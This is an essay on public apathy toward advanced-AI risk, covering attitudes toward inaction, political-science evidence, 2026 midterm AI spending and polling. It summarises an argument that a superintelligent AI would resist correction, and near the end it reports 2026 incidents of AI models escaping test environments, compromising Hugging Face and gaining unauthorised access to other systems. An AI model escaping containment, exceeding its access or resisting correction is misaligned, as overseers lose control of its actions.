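# Apathy About Whether Advanced AI Goes Well, and Why It Matters for AI Safety

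## What counts as apathy about advanced AI?

The term "apathy about advanced AI" is used loosely for several largely unrelated attitudes among people who do nothing to influence how the technology turns out. Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Some people who work on AI safety believe that apathy about it does as much harm as open resistance to safety measures. Judging that belief requires knowing why people do nothing.

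### The worry in brief

Superintelligence is advanced AI that is far more capable than people. A petition against building it refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans "on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to CBS News in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what people intend.

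Some researchers want the alignment work done beforehand, and the physicist Max Tegmark gave a short version of the argument in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). An AI that can do most intellectual work can also do AI research. Each generation could then design a better one with fewer people involved, and the time between generations could shrink from years to weeks or hours. A system far more capable than people would have reason to protect itself and gather resources, because both help with almost any open-ended goal. If its goal does not fit human needs, people lose out as a side effect. Tegmark notes that humans drove the West African black rhino extinct in much this way, without hating rhinos. On this argument, there may be no second attempt, because a system far more capable than its makers may also resist correction. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher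 at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that there was not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence, as TechCentral.ie reported in *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*.

A person's p(doom) is their own estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe, and these estimates vary widely. Hubinger put extinction above 10% within ten years. *He who fights monsters... and AI*, in New Humanist, reports a median of 5% from a 2023 survey of AI experts, but that figure covers a hundred years, assumes superintelligence arrives, and includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought the danger was smaller than that of an asteroid strike. The estimates cover different outcomes and conditions, so they are a poor guide to who is more worried.

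### Six ways of doing nothing

Imagine a campaigner writes to seven acquaintances, asking each to urge their member of parliament to require safety tests before companies release advanced AI. Six of the seven do nothing.

Gwen drives a delivery van and uses a chatbot to tidy up her emails. She has never heard anyone connect chatbots with human extinction, so she takes the letter for a scam and throws it away. She is unaware, and it would be odd to blame her for not caring. Max Winga, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, thinks most people are in Gwen's position. In an interview for CryptoSlate's *‘People deserve to know this threat is coming’*, he blamed ignorance rather than apathy. Unawareness is hard to measure accurately. The Existential Risk Observatory, which began surveying it in December 2022, asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within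 a century, and counts as unaware anyone who leaves out AI or a near-synonym. This also counts people who know the argument well but think nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are more likely.

Someone like Joe, who has heard the warnings about advanced AI and finds them plausible enough but is two months behind on rent, could easily be called apathetic. The issue has low salience for him, meaning that it ranks low among the things he thinks about or votes on. In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, M. F. Robbins (2026) sides with people like Joe against what he regards as an elite obsession, writing that most people "have bigger problems". An Indian Express editorial from the same month, *AI can kill humanity in a decade?*, described the same reaction less sympathetically, placing AI in a queue of threats behind nuclear weapons, heat waves and rising seas. Joe does care, however.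 Indifference in the strict sense means not caring, or hardly caring, how advanced AI turns out. The test is what someone would do with the rent paid and a free afternoon, and Joe would probably spend some of that time writing a letter about AI.

Farida has the free afternoon and still does not write, because she assumes somebody is already dealing with the problem. Regulators test medicines and aircraft, so she supposes they test AI too, but she has never checked. This is complacency, which means assuming without examination that advanced AI will turn out well or that others will make sure it does. In *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, Craig Oliver (2026) describes something similar among the trainers at his gym, who brought up the end of the world themselves and dismissed it within thirty seconds because there is always a scare. Oliver had reported on the millennium bug,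 the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began, and he can see why people shrug. But a scare that came to nothing is weak evidence that nothing needed doing. He points out that the computers kept working because thousands of people had spent two years correcting dates.

Piotr reads about AI most nights and thinks it may kill his children. He leaves the letter unanswered because he is sure that the companies will carry on whatever parliament decides. This is resignation, which means caring about the outcome but believing that nothing can change it. Piotr's resignation rests on an inevitability belief, which is the view that somebody will build advanced AI whatever anyone else does. That belief doesn't always lead to resignation, since a researcher who holds it may work all the harder on making AI safe. PauseAI, in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a guide for its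 own campaigners, compares the resigned reaction to receiving a cancer diagnosis. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes an insider's variant, in which an engineer expects superintelligence to kill everyone, believes that his own choices barely change the odds, and meanwhile enjoys the salary.

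Acceptance is being content with whatever happens, including AI replacing humans. Lars, a retired biologist, thinks that species come and go, and he doesn't mind if machines come after us. Tegmark lists two versions of acceptance among the replies he hears, that humanity deserves its end and that machine life is the natural next stage. Elon Musk has voiced a milder and more ambiguous form. According to CryptoSlate, he told a panel that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the other possibility and would at least like to be alive to see it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected this attitude in 2026. He wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI and also questioned the inevitability belief, according to Common Dreams in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

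Ruth is a statistician who has read the books and thinks they are wrong. Her reasons might resemble those of the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Scott Alexander quotes and answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker holds that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that the case for danger needs only the common-sense fact that each generation of models is more intelligent than the last and that some generation will pass us. Other sceptics object to how people describe the risk. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, contends that the AI industry itself imposed the extinction story, while Noema's *The Politics Of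 Superintelligence* argues that talk of future machines draws attention from harms people already suffer, such as algorithmic surveillance of warehouse workers. These sceptics are not apathetic, because they have reached a reasoned judgement that the risk is small, distant or badly described, but a campaigner whose letter goes unanswered cannot tell whether the cause is scepticism or apathy.

The seventh acquaintance, Colin, does write to his member of parliament, and asks her to vote against the tests. Such opposition can come from scepticism or commercial interest. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* dismisses the takeover scenario and opposes a treaty banning superintelligence, partly because an AI that could help design a deadly virus could also help design the vaccine. But it supports government standards for powerful systems, so an opponent of one safety measure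 need not oppose them all. As an example of commercial interest, TechCentral.ie describes a 2026 gathering of G20 technology ministers, with several AI company heads taking part, at which the US government pressed other countries not to interfere with AI.

| Attitude | What the person believes | What they do | What would change their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware (Gwen) | Nothing in particular; AI is a handy tool | Ignores the subject | Hearing of the risk from someone she trusts |
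| Ranks it low (Joe) | The risk may be real, but other troubles come first | Puts it off | A link to his own troubles, or a request that costs him little |
| Complacent (Farida) | It will be fine, or someone is dealing with it | Leaves it to others | Finding out who is in charge and what they have actually done |
| Resigned (Piotr) | The danger is grave and nothing can avert it | Worries, then gives up | Examples of people changing the course of a technology |
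| Accepting (Lars) | Whatever comes is all right | Watches with interest | A different view of what would be lost, perhaps by thinking of particular people |
| Sceptical (Ruth) | The risk is small, distant or badly described | Works on something else, or argues | Better evidence or arguments about the risk |
| Actively opposed (Colin) | Safety measures cost more than they are worth | Lobbies against them | Evidence, if he is a sceptic; different incentives, if he has money at stake |

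Suppose the campaigner sends everyone a leaflet about the danger. Gwen may act on it. Joe already agreed with it, and Piotr will probably just worry more. Piotr needs a reason to think that letters work. ControlAI can offer one, because its supporters flooded congressional offices with calls before a proposed ten-year moratorium on US state AI regulation was voted down 99 to 1, though a margin that wide suggests the moratorium had little support to begin with. Neither the leaflet nor the vote gives Ruth any reason to revise her judgement. Field-building, which means recruiting, training, funding and connecting people to work on a problem, can fail because of the same mismatch. A course in alignment gives a worried programmer something to do, but it has no obvious appeal for someone who would be content for humanity to disappear.

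Some silent people fit none of these descriptions. They are worried and think action might help, but keep quiet because they expect ridicule. PauseAI discusses this fear at length and quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune saying that admitting worry was once almost dangerous for a career. If enough people keep quiet for this reason, the result is pluralistic ignorance, where many people privately hold a view and each wrongly thinks that few others do.

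We also can't always tell Farida from Ruth. Oliver's gym trainers may have been complacent, or they may have been summarizing a fair inference from the long run of failed prophecies that PauseAI itself concedes. It depends on whether they had looked into the matter, and a thirty-second conversation will rarely settle that.

### Who has called apathy a barrier?

The claim that apathy hinders AI safety has no standard version. People have made it in newspapers, on campaign pages and in forum posts, and they disagree about who is apathetic.

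People have complained that the risks of advanced AI are neglected for about as long as they have worried about them. The mathematician I. J. Good, who described self-improving machines in 1965, already found it curious that people outside science fiction so seldom raised the problem of controlling one. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek directed the complaint at experts, in an article for The Independent that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge lists as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*. If aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, the four wrote, humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on, yet this was more or less its response to AI. They pointed out that little serious research on the problem went on outside a few non-profit institutes. Russell later responded to experts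 who had given reasons for not worrying in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*, so it is at least as much a reply to sceptics as a charge of complacency.

Tegmark's 2023 essay widened the accusation to nearly everybody. He compared the situation to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which people fail to act on an approaching asteroid, and summed up the most influential responses to AI as "denial, mockery, and resignation". Of the thirteen replies he then lists, some are resigned or accepting, and one, that we have already taken all necessary precautions, is complacent. Several others are arguments, among them that human-level AI is impossible, that it is a long way off, and that discussing extinction distracts from more pressing harms. Tegmark answers these arguments, but classing them as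 denial may make apathy look more common than it is.

MIRI's *Communications in Hard Mode* (2024) is the nearest thing to a manifesto against apathy about AI. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that calls for an international halt to the development of advanced general AI. The author, Mitch, taught high-school English for nineteen years before joining its communications team, and he had already struggled with apathy in the classroom. "Apathy will be the death of us," he writes. By apathy he means indifference to the outcome, acceptance of whatever comes, the belief that nothing can be done, or the fantasy that some unseen adults will take care of the problem. His list does not include Gwen, Joe or Ruth. His evidence is personal, drawn from teaching and from having almost not applied for the job himself. He also asserts that most bystanders dislike what they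 see once they find the motivation to look. If he is right, the main task is to get people to look, but that will not produce the agreement he expects if many of them come away unconvinced, as Ruth did.

Later writers have put less weight on character. Yudkowsky and Soares explain inaction partly by optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate the likelihood of disaster, according to a summary by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, instead criticise campaigners, whose talk of extinction has not produced sustained mobilisation. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, struggle to grasp exponential growth, and find nothing in an extinction story that they can connect with themselves. If so, a better message might reach people whom Mitch would call apathetic. *Why Did We Stop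 Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes a simpler lapse of attention. After the alarm of a few years earlier, people began using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties, and stopped talking about the end of the world.

In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2026), Rutger Bregman accuses a narrower group of liberals, journalists and academics of denying what AI can do, and compares them to the political right when it denied climate change. The record on capabilities supports him. The longest coding task that AI could complete alone, measured by the time a skilled person would need, grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026. Bregman says that society is sleepwalking, but he argues against a moratorium on AI because he expects the data centres to move to autocracies. MIRI wants a halt that might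 last decades. If disagreement about the remedy counted as apathy, each would have to call the other apathetic, though both are plainly alarmed.

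## Can indifference do as much harm as opposition?

The case for taking apathy as seriously as opposition is mostly a case about how laws get made. It has four premises:

1. Measures that make advanced AI safer cost something. A company that has to test a model before release loses time to its rivals, and a company that sells across the United States may face a different set of rules in every state.
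2. Those who would bear the cost resist, since each of them has a lot to lose.
3. Most people favour the measures but don't rank the issue high, so they put no pressure on politicians.
4. Politicians yield to pressure more readily than to opinions on which nobody acts.

A measure most people want can therefore fail, and the majority who stay quiet contribute to the failure along with the minority who resist, though not necessarily equally.

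The third premise concerns salience rather than indifference. Joe, with his overdue rent, and Piotr, who has given up, both care how AI turns out, yet neither puts any pressure on politicians. So if the argument works, it shows that inaction does harm whatever the reason for it. Anyone who blames people who don't care must also show that such people make up much of the inactive majority. Ruth, the sceptic, may not belong to that majority, because she sees little need for the measure.

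### How 300 voters can outweigh 700

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why resistance and passivity tend to occur together. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $100 million each and would be worth $10 to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $1 billion, twice what the companies would lose. But each company has good reason to spend millions on stopping the rule, while hardly anyone will give up an afternoon for $10. People who stay at home also get their $10 if others do the work. Economists call this free riding, and it gets worse as a group grows, because each member's effort matters less to the result. A person who thinks advanced AI may kill her has far more than $10 at stake, but she still has a reason to free ride, because one letter from her would barely change the odds.

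The same imbalance can appear in elections. Imagine 1,000 voters, of whom 700 favour a safety rule and 300 oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents choose a candidate on this issue, and everyone else votes on other issues, a candidate who backs the rule gains 14 votes and loses 30. She loses 16 votes overall, even though most voters agree with her about the rule.

| Invented case | Votes gained | Votes lost | Net |
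|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of 700 supporters and 10% of 300 opponents vote on the rule | 14 | 30 | −16 |
| The supporters' share rises to 5% | 35 | 30 | +5 |
| The opponents' share falls to 3% instead | 14 | 9 | +5 |
| The shares stay at 2% and 10%, but 100 opponents become supporters | 16 | 20 | −4 |

Either rousing some supporters or calming some opponents turns the loss of 16 votes into a gain of 5. On these figures, the majority's lack of interest does as much harm as the minority's intensity, though different figures could change that. Each percentage point is seven votes among the 700 supporters but only three among the 300 opponents, so the same result takes a shift of three points among supporters or seven among opponents. Supporters are not necessarily easier to shift, because going from 2% to 5% means finding two and a half times as many people who will vote on AI.

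Changing people's minds helps less than one might expect. If 100 opponents came to support the rule but cared as little about it as its other supporters, the candidate would still lose a net 4 votes by backing it, even though 80% of the electorate would agree with her. Support would have to rise above 83% before the rule gained her votes overall. A campaign could therefore persuade people that AI is dangerous and still not change the law, if the issue remained a low priority for them.

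### Does attention change policy?

Political scientists have tested the fourth premise, that politicians need to feel pressure, by comparing policy with public opinion. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) estimated support in each US state for 39 policies on matters such as abortion, health care and education. State policy was highly responsive, meaning that a state was more likely to adopt a measure the more its citizens supported it, but it was congruent with majority opinion only half the time. Matsusaka (2025) cites several later studies with similar results, and found that individual legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time.

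Salience seems to account for part of the gap. Lax and Phillips found that policy matched opinion more often on prominent issues. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper reached a similar conclusion by studying the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), he writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of his book, managers have powerful tools for shaping regulation, but those tools are decisive only while an issue is too dull to engage voters. Voters once paid little attention to accounting firms' conflicts of interest, for example.

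Olson's account has limits. American Affairs describes a study by Mark A. Smith of well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest lobbying spenders, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. Smith argues that this is because the issues that unite businesses are often prominent, so politicians have to consider how voters will react. Burstein, reviewing the wider literature, likewise concluded that public opinion has a substantial effect on policy, that the effect is stronger on issues the public considers important, and that it remains strong after accounting for political organisations and elites.

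Not all the evidence agrees. *Democracy's Denominator* covers hundreds of issues on the US national agenda between 1947 and 2000 and reports little or no relationship between opinion and policy, and a negative one on issues that attracted heavy media attention. Its results differ from those of other studies partly because it started with the agenda, while many studies start with whatever pollsters happened to ask about. People may pay most attention when the government is already doing something they dislike, so the negative relationship doesn't necessarily mean that attention backfires. Still, because the study covers national issues, its results bear more directly on a federal AI law than the findings from the states do.

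Hare and Monogan (2018), in *The democratic deficit on salient issues*, studied what happens when the same issue becomes more prominent. They re-examined seven of the policies that Lax and Phillips had examined as of 2008, this time using 2014 as the reference year. Immigration and health care had become bigger news in the meantime, with New York Times coverage rising by 26% for the immigration policies and 35% for the health policies. Americans expected President Obama to act on immigration without Congress, and the launch of his health insurance scheme had been botched. Hare and Monogan asked 1,000 people about each of the seven policies and used a statistical model to estimate opinion in every state.

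The gap between majority opinion and policy had narrowed somewhat. States were more likely to follow majority opinion when the majority was large. Medical marijuana had majority support in all fifty states, and 16 of the 18 states with the highest support allowed it. But some very large gaps remained despite public attention. Majorities in 44 states supported doctor-assisted suicide, but only five states permitted it. Majorities in every state wanted employers to check workers' immigration status through E-Verify, but only 19 states required any employers to do so.

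Of the seven, E-Verify most resembles a safety test for AI, because the public likes it and the burden falls on employers. The 19 states that required it were not the ones where it was most popular. Olson would probably have blamed the employers, but the comparison doesn't establish that. Hare and Monogan are also careful about causes, because they have data from only two points in time. They repeated the survey only for policies on prominent subjects, so we don't know whether obscure policies improved just as much.

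Public opinion may also have less influence on AI policy when the issue is hard, meaning that people need background knowledge to form a view. In earlier research on one hard issue, state mandates for universal health insurance, the preferences of elites mattered more than public opinion. Rules on how to test a frontier model look similarly hard. A ban on superintelligence is easier to understand, whatever its other merits, so public attention might do more for a ban than for a testing rule.

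### The money in the 2026 elections

The second premise, that those who bear the cost resist, is only half true of the AI industry, which funded both sides in the 2026 US midterm elections. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker showing that these super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while the other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards.

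The table's figures for federal races up to 20 October come from a CNBC count in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The larger totals and the election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known funders | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic |
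| Federal races to 20 October | About $34 million | $39 million (all groups favouring safeguards) |
| Total for the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

On these figures the side that wants regulation spent slightly more, but that doesn't mean the quiet majority had become politically active. In Olson's theory, one member of a group can gain so much from a shared benefit that it will pay for it alone, and Public First looks a little like that. Its parent organisation said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) put Anthropic's share at $20 million, while Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put it at half the total. The organisation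 does not have to disclose its donors. Citation Needed, which runs the tracker, notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would suit its own business. If they are right, two concentrated interests are competing, and one happens to want something the public also wants.

Lobbying fits Culpepper's idea of quiet politics better. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). That is nearly as much as Leading the Future spent on the midterms, and few voters will have noticed it. In his later article *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper judged that this kind of influence, on issues that get little public attention, was still thriving even though politics in general had become much noisier.

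Arizona Capitol Times (2026) describes a library of more than 175 election ads paid for by AI super PACs and reports that most of the ads don't discuss AI as an issue either. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes one that praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Ads like this help or hurt a politician on grounds other than AI. They don't make more people vote on AI, but other politicians can draw a lesson from the result. Molly White, who writes Citation Needed, told Michigan Public in June that each side would use its victories as a kind of threat to other candidates.

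The biggest attempt to teach such a lesson targeted Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-sponsored the state's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the June primary, 39% to 35%. But Stan notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who supported AI safety could still vote against Bores.

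The results in November were quite different. Leading the Future's high success rate came largely from safe seats. The side that AI and cryptocurrency committees backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Most of that money came from cryptocurrency, including $64 million in Ohio. The AI industry's largest loss in a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican whom her opponent called "Data Center Darline". Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue much more than pro-AI money.

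He may be right, but the results are weak evidence for his view. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and that voters were angry about living costs and a war with Iran. A Republican backed by AI money might well have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found no candidate who was definitively winning or losing on AI alone.

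Local votes show more clearly what happens when people do care. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. The public had an obvious reason to care about a warehouse-sized building that might raise its electricity bills. But voting against a data centre doesn't show support for safety testing, and the data centre may simply be built in the next county. People can pay close attention to AI without addressing existential risk at all.

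Nobody has directly compared the harm from indifference with the harm from opposition. Hare and Monogan tracked a change in salience but didn't measure how strong the lobbying was against each policy, and the election tallies cover money but not how many people based their vote on AI. A proper test would compare similar AI bills in many states, some with heavy lobbying and little public interest, and others with little lobbying and strong public interest. Until someone does this, we can say only that indifference could do as much harm as opposition under certain conditions, as in the example of the 1,000 voters.

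### Who benefits when nothing passes

Indifference systematically favours existing law. A federal bill has to pass the House and the Senate and escape a presidential veto, so an opponent can win by stopping it at any one of these points. According to NDTV Profit's report, this is why even modest access to lawmakers is useful to Leading the Future. Supporters of a new safety law need sustained attention from many people, which its opponents can do without.

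The same obstacles protect safety laws that have already passed. Leading the Future wants Congress to override state rules, which would also require a federal statute. If the public loses interest and Congress does nothing, New York keeps its RAISE Act. Apathy therefore doesn't always hurt the safety side, and campaigners defending an existing law may need less public pressure than those seeking a new one.

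Some people doubt that the public matters much either way. Many safety decisions never reach a legislature, such as how long a company tests a model or whether it delays a release. A few thousand engineers and executives have far more say in these than voters do. Insiders can also influence politics. NDTV Profit reports that after the Bores race, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman abandoned a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, about three times what the network had spent on defeating Bores. This suggests that a campaigner with limited time might do better to focus on apathy inside the companies.

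Insiders may not be able to replace the public. The employees were reacting to a highly visible election fight, and might not have objected to the same donation if nobody outside had been watching. They could take money away from one side, but they couldn't pass a law. The objection is strongest for decisions companies make in private and weakest for anything that requires legislation.

### When the public is frightened

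The argument so far assumes that more public attention would be good for safety. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, agrees, and told New Humanist that public awareness is "one of the most important factors" in managing catastrophic risk. The essay that quotes him, however, is largely a warning about fear. It argues that frightened democracies adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, then regret it once the fear has passed. It holds that good laws are open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible, and by that standard it faults even fairly cautious measures. Neither the British nor the American AI safety institute was created by legislation, and the EU's AI Act has periodic reviews but no expiry date that would force lawmakers to renew it.

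These are reasonable worries, although the essay doesn't identify an AI law that panic has made tyrannical. When the essay was published, both institutes could only make recommendations. Several of the essay's complaints are about haste and secrecy, which public attention might reduce. If people are indifferent until a disaster and terrified afterwards, they may get worse laws than if they had taken a steady interest. A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a fixed date, would meet part of the objection without requiring anyone to care less.

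Polarisation is a more immediate danger. Early in 2026 the two parties were almost equally concerned about AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. By November many Democrats were running against the technology industry, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes politicians who saw their victories as a mandate to go after it. Some conservative advertising also made AI regulation a partisan issue. In Kansas, White reports, one group warned that the left-wing politicians Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate AI "for their benefit".

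This could go wrong in the invented electorate. Suppose an alarming campaign raises the share of supporters who vote based on the safety rule from 2% to 5%, but also ties the rule to one party. In response, 200 supporters from the other party turn against the rule and care as much as the existing opponents do. The candidate who backs the rule now gains 25 votes and loses 50, leaving her 25 votes down, compared with 16 before the campaign.

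Both networks have guarded against this by running one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told campaigners for regulation that they would need a broad coalition, because no AI law can pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

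## How worried is the public, and how high does AI rank?

In the example of the 1,000 voters, 2% of those who favoured a safety rule would choose a candidate because of it. Pollsters seldom ask real voters whether such a rule would decide their vote. They ask about three other things, and it is easy to quote the answers as if they all measured the same thing.

Awareness means having connected AI with human extinction at all, which Gwen has not done. Concern is how much the possibility worries someone once they think about it. Joe has both, but the issue has little salience for him. Accurately quoted polls could support either the claim that Americans were alarmed about AI in 2026 or the claim that they were not. In one poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, and in another, 1% called AI the country's biggest issue.

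### Who thinks of AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory's question about likely causes of human extinction is a strict test of awareness because it doesn't mention AI. Otto, who published the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted "robots" or "computers" as a mention of AI, but not "technology". By this measure, awareness rose from 7% of participants in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey.

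Otto recruited only 300 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In a random sample of that size, chance can move the result three to five percentage points up or down, so the rise from 12% to 15% could be noise. The later rise to 24% is probably too big to be noise, although people who answer online surveys for money may come across AI more than most. Otto calls the method rough. Some participants didn't take the questions seriously and others contradicted themselves, and he trusts the upward trend more than the 24% figure.

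He also thinks majority support for rules aimed specifically at extinction is still unlikely. That may be too pessimistic, because people can favour a rule without having thought of the reason for it themselves. Even some of the people he classed as unaware supported far-reaching measures such as a government-mandated pause.

Polls from 2023 show how much prompting can affect people's answers. In April, 12% of Otto's participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction. In May, 54% of the 1,819 adults in a Quinnipiac University poll said AI would threaten humanity and 31% said it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published a week earlier, about six in ten saw a threat. Some of the gap comes from the wording, since AI could threaten humanity without wiping it out. But many people probably recognised the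 worry when a pollster described it and otherwise hardly thought about it.

### High concern and low rank before September 2026

In June 2026, pollsters working for the news site Puck asked 1,012 likely voters to pick the biggest issue facing the country from a list of sixteen. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of another 3% (*June 2026 Omnibus Topline*, 2026). The cost of living came first with 29%, or 46% including second choices. Yet 43% of the same voters said AI would be more harmful than helpful for humanity, while 36% said it would be more helpful.

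The 1% probably understates how much AI mattered to people, because the list made them choose between AI and the things they feared it would affect. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to run on his interstate around the clock. His main concern about AI is the loss of jobs, including his own. If Puck's pollsters had asked him, he could reasonably have chosen "jobs and the economy" rather than AI. Puck's sample was also fairly old, with 35% aged 65 or over, and younger Americans tend to worry more about AI.

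An open question avoids the problem of a fixed list by letting respondents name any issue. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 adults, conducted from 6 to 12 July. The 2,779 registered voters among them named the one issue they most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress discuss. Economic matters came first with 29%, followed by government ethics with 9%, immigration with 7% and healthcare with 5%. Pew shows every answer that reached 4%, and AI is not among them.

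The same survey suggests a reason other than apathy for AI's low ranking. Asked which party they agreed with on AI policy, 51% of adults answered neither. Pew asked about twelve policy areas, and the next highest figure for "neither" was 33%, on the budget deficit. Voters who care about AI but agree with neither party on it have no obvious way to vote on the issue. The low ranking may therefore partly reflect what the parties were offering in July rather than how voters felt about AI.

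Complacency is a less convincing explanation, at least in Farida's form, where people assume that regulators are already dealing with the problem. Most Americans evidently didn't think so. In a May 2026 CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,064 adults, two-thirds said that government policy probably or certainly would not ensure appropriate use of AI (CBS News, 2026). "Appropriate use" could mean anything from schoolwork to weapons, though, so the survey is weak evidence of what people believed about superintelligence.

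### September 2026

Over the summer, AI companies disclosed that their systems had escaped from tests. OpenAI announced in late July that models under evaluation had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Meta acknowledged one incident. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, cited these incidents on 3 September when he announced a bill to ban superintelligence, which the Texas Democrat Greg Casar is sponsoring in the House. The bill was the most drastic political proposal of the month, but it came before the public alarm, so it can't have been a response to it.

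The alarm began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused the two companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and wrote that AI developers sincerely thought the technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Mason (2026), in *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, reports that Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

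Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. That figure counts each time the post appeared on a screen, including repeat views by the same person, so it doesn't measure how many people read the warning. The story became much bigger when Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied and confirmed a resigning colleague's accusation while keeping his own job.

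Such estimates were not new. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. But now people outside the field were listening. Axios explains that people inside an AI lab can use a p(doom) of 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders heard it the way passengers would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Others suspected marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

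When asked about extinction on Thursday 10 September, President Trump said he had no concerns about it. He was worried about losing the lead over China, which he put at about a year. Los Angeles Times' *'It's going to be fine'* (2026) quotes another of his answers that week: "We'll always have something to stop them." This sounds like Farida, because he assumes a safeguard exists without examining one. His point about China is different because it is about what the US would lose by being cautious, and people who take the risk seriously sometimes make it too.

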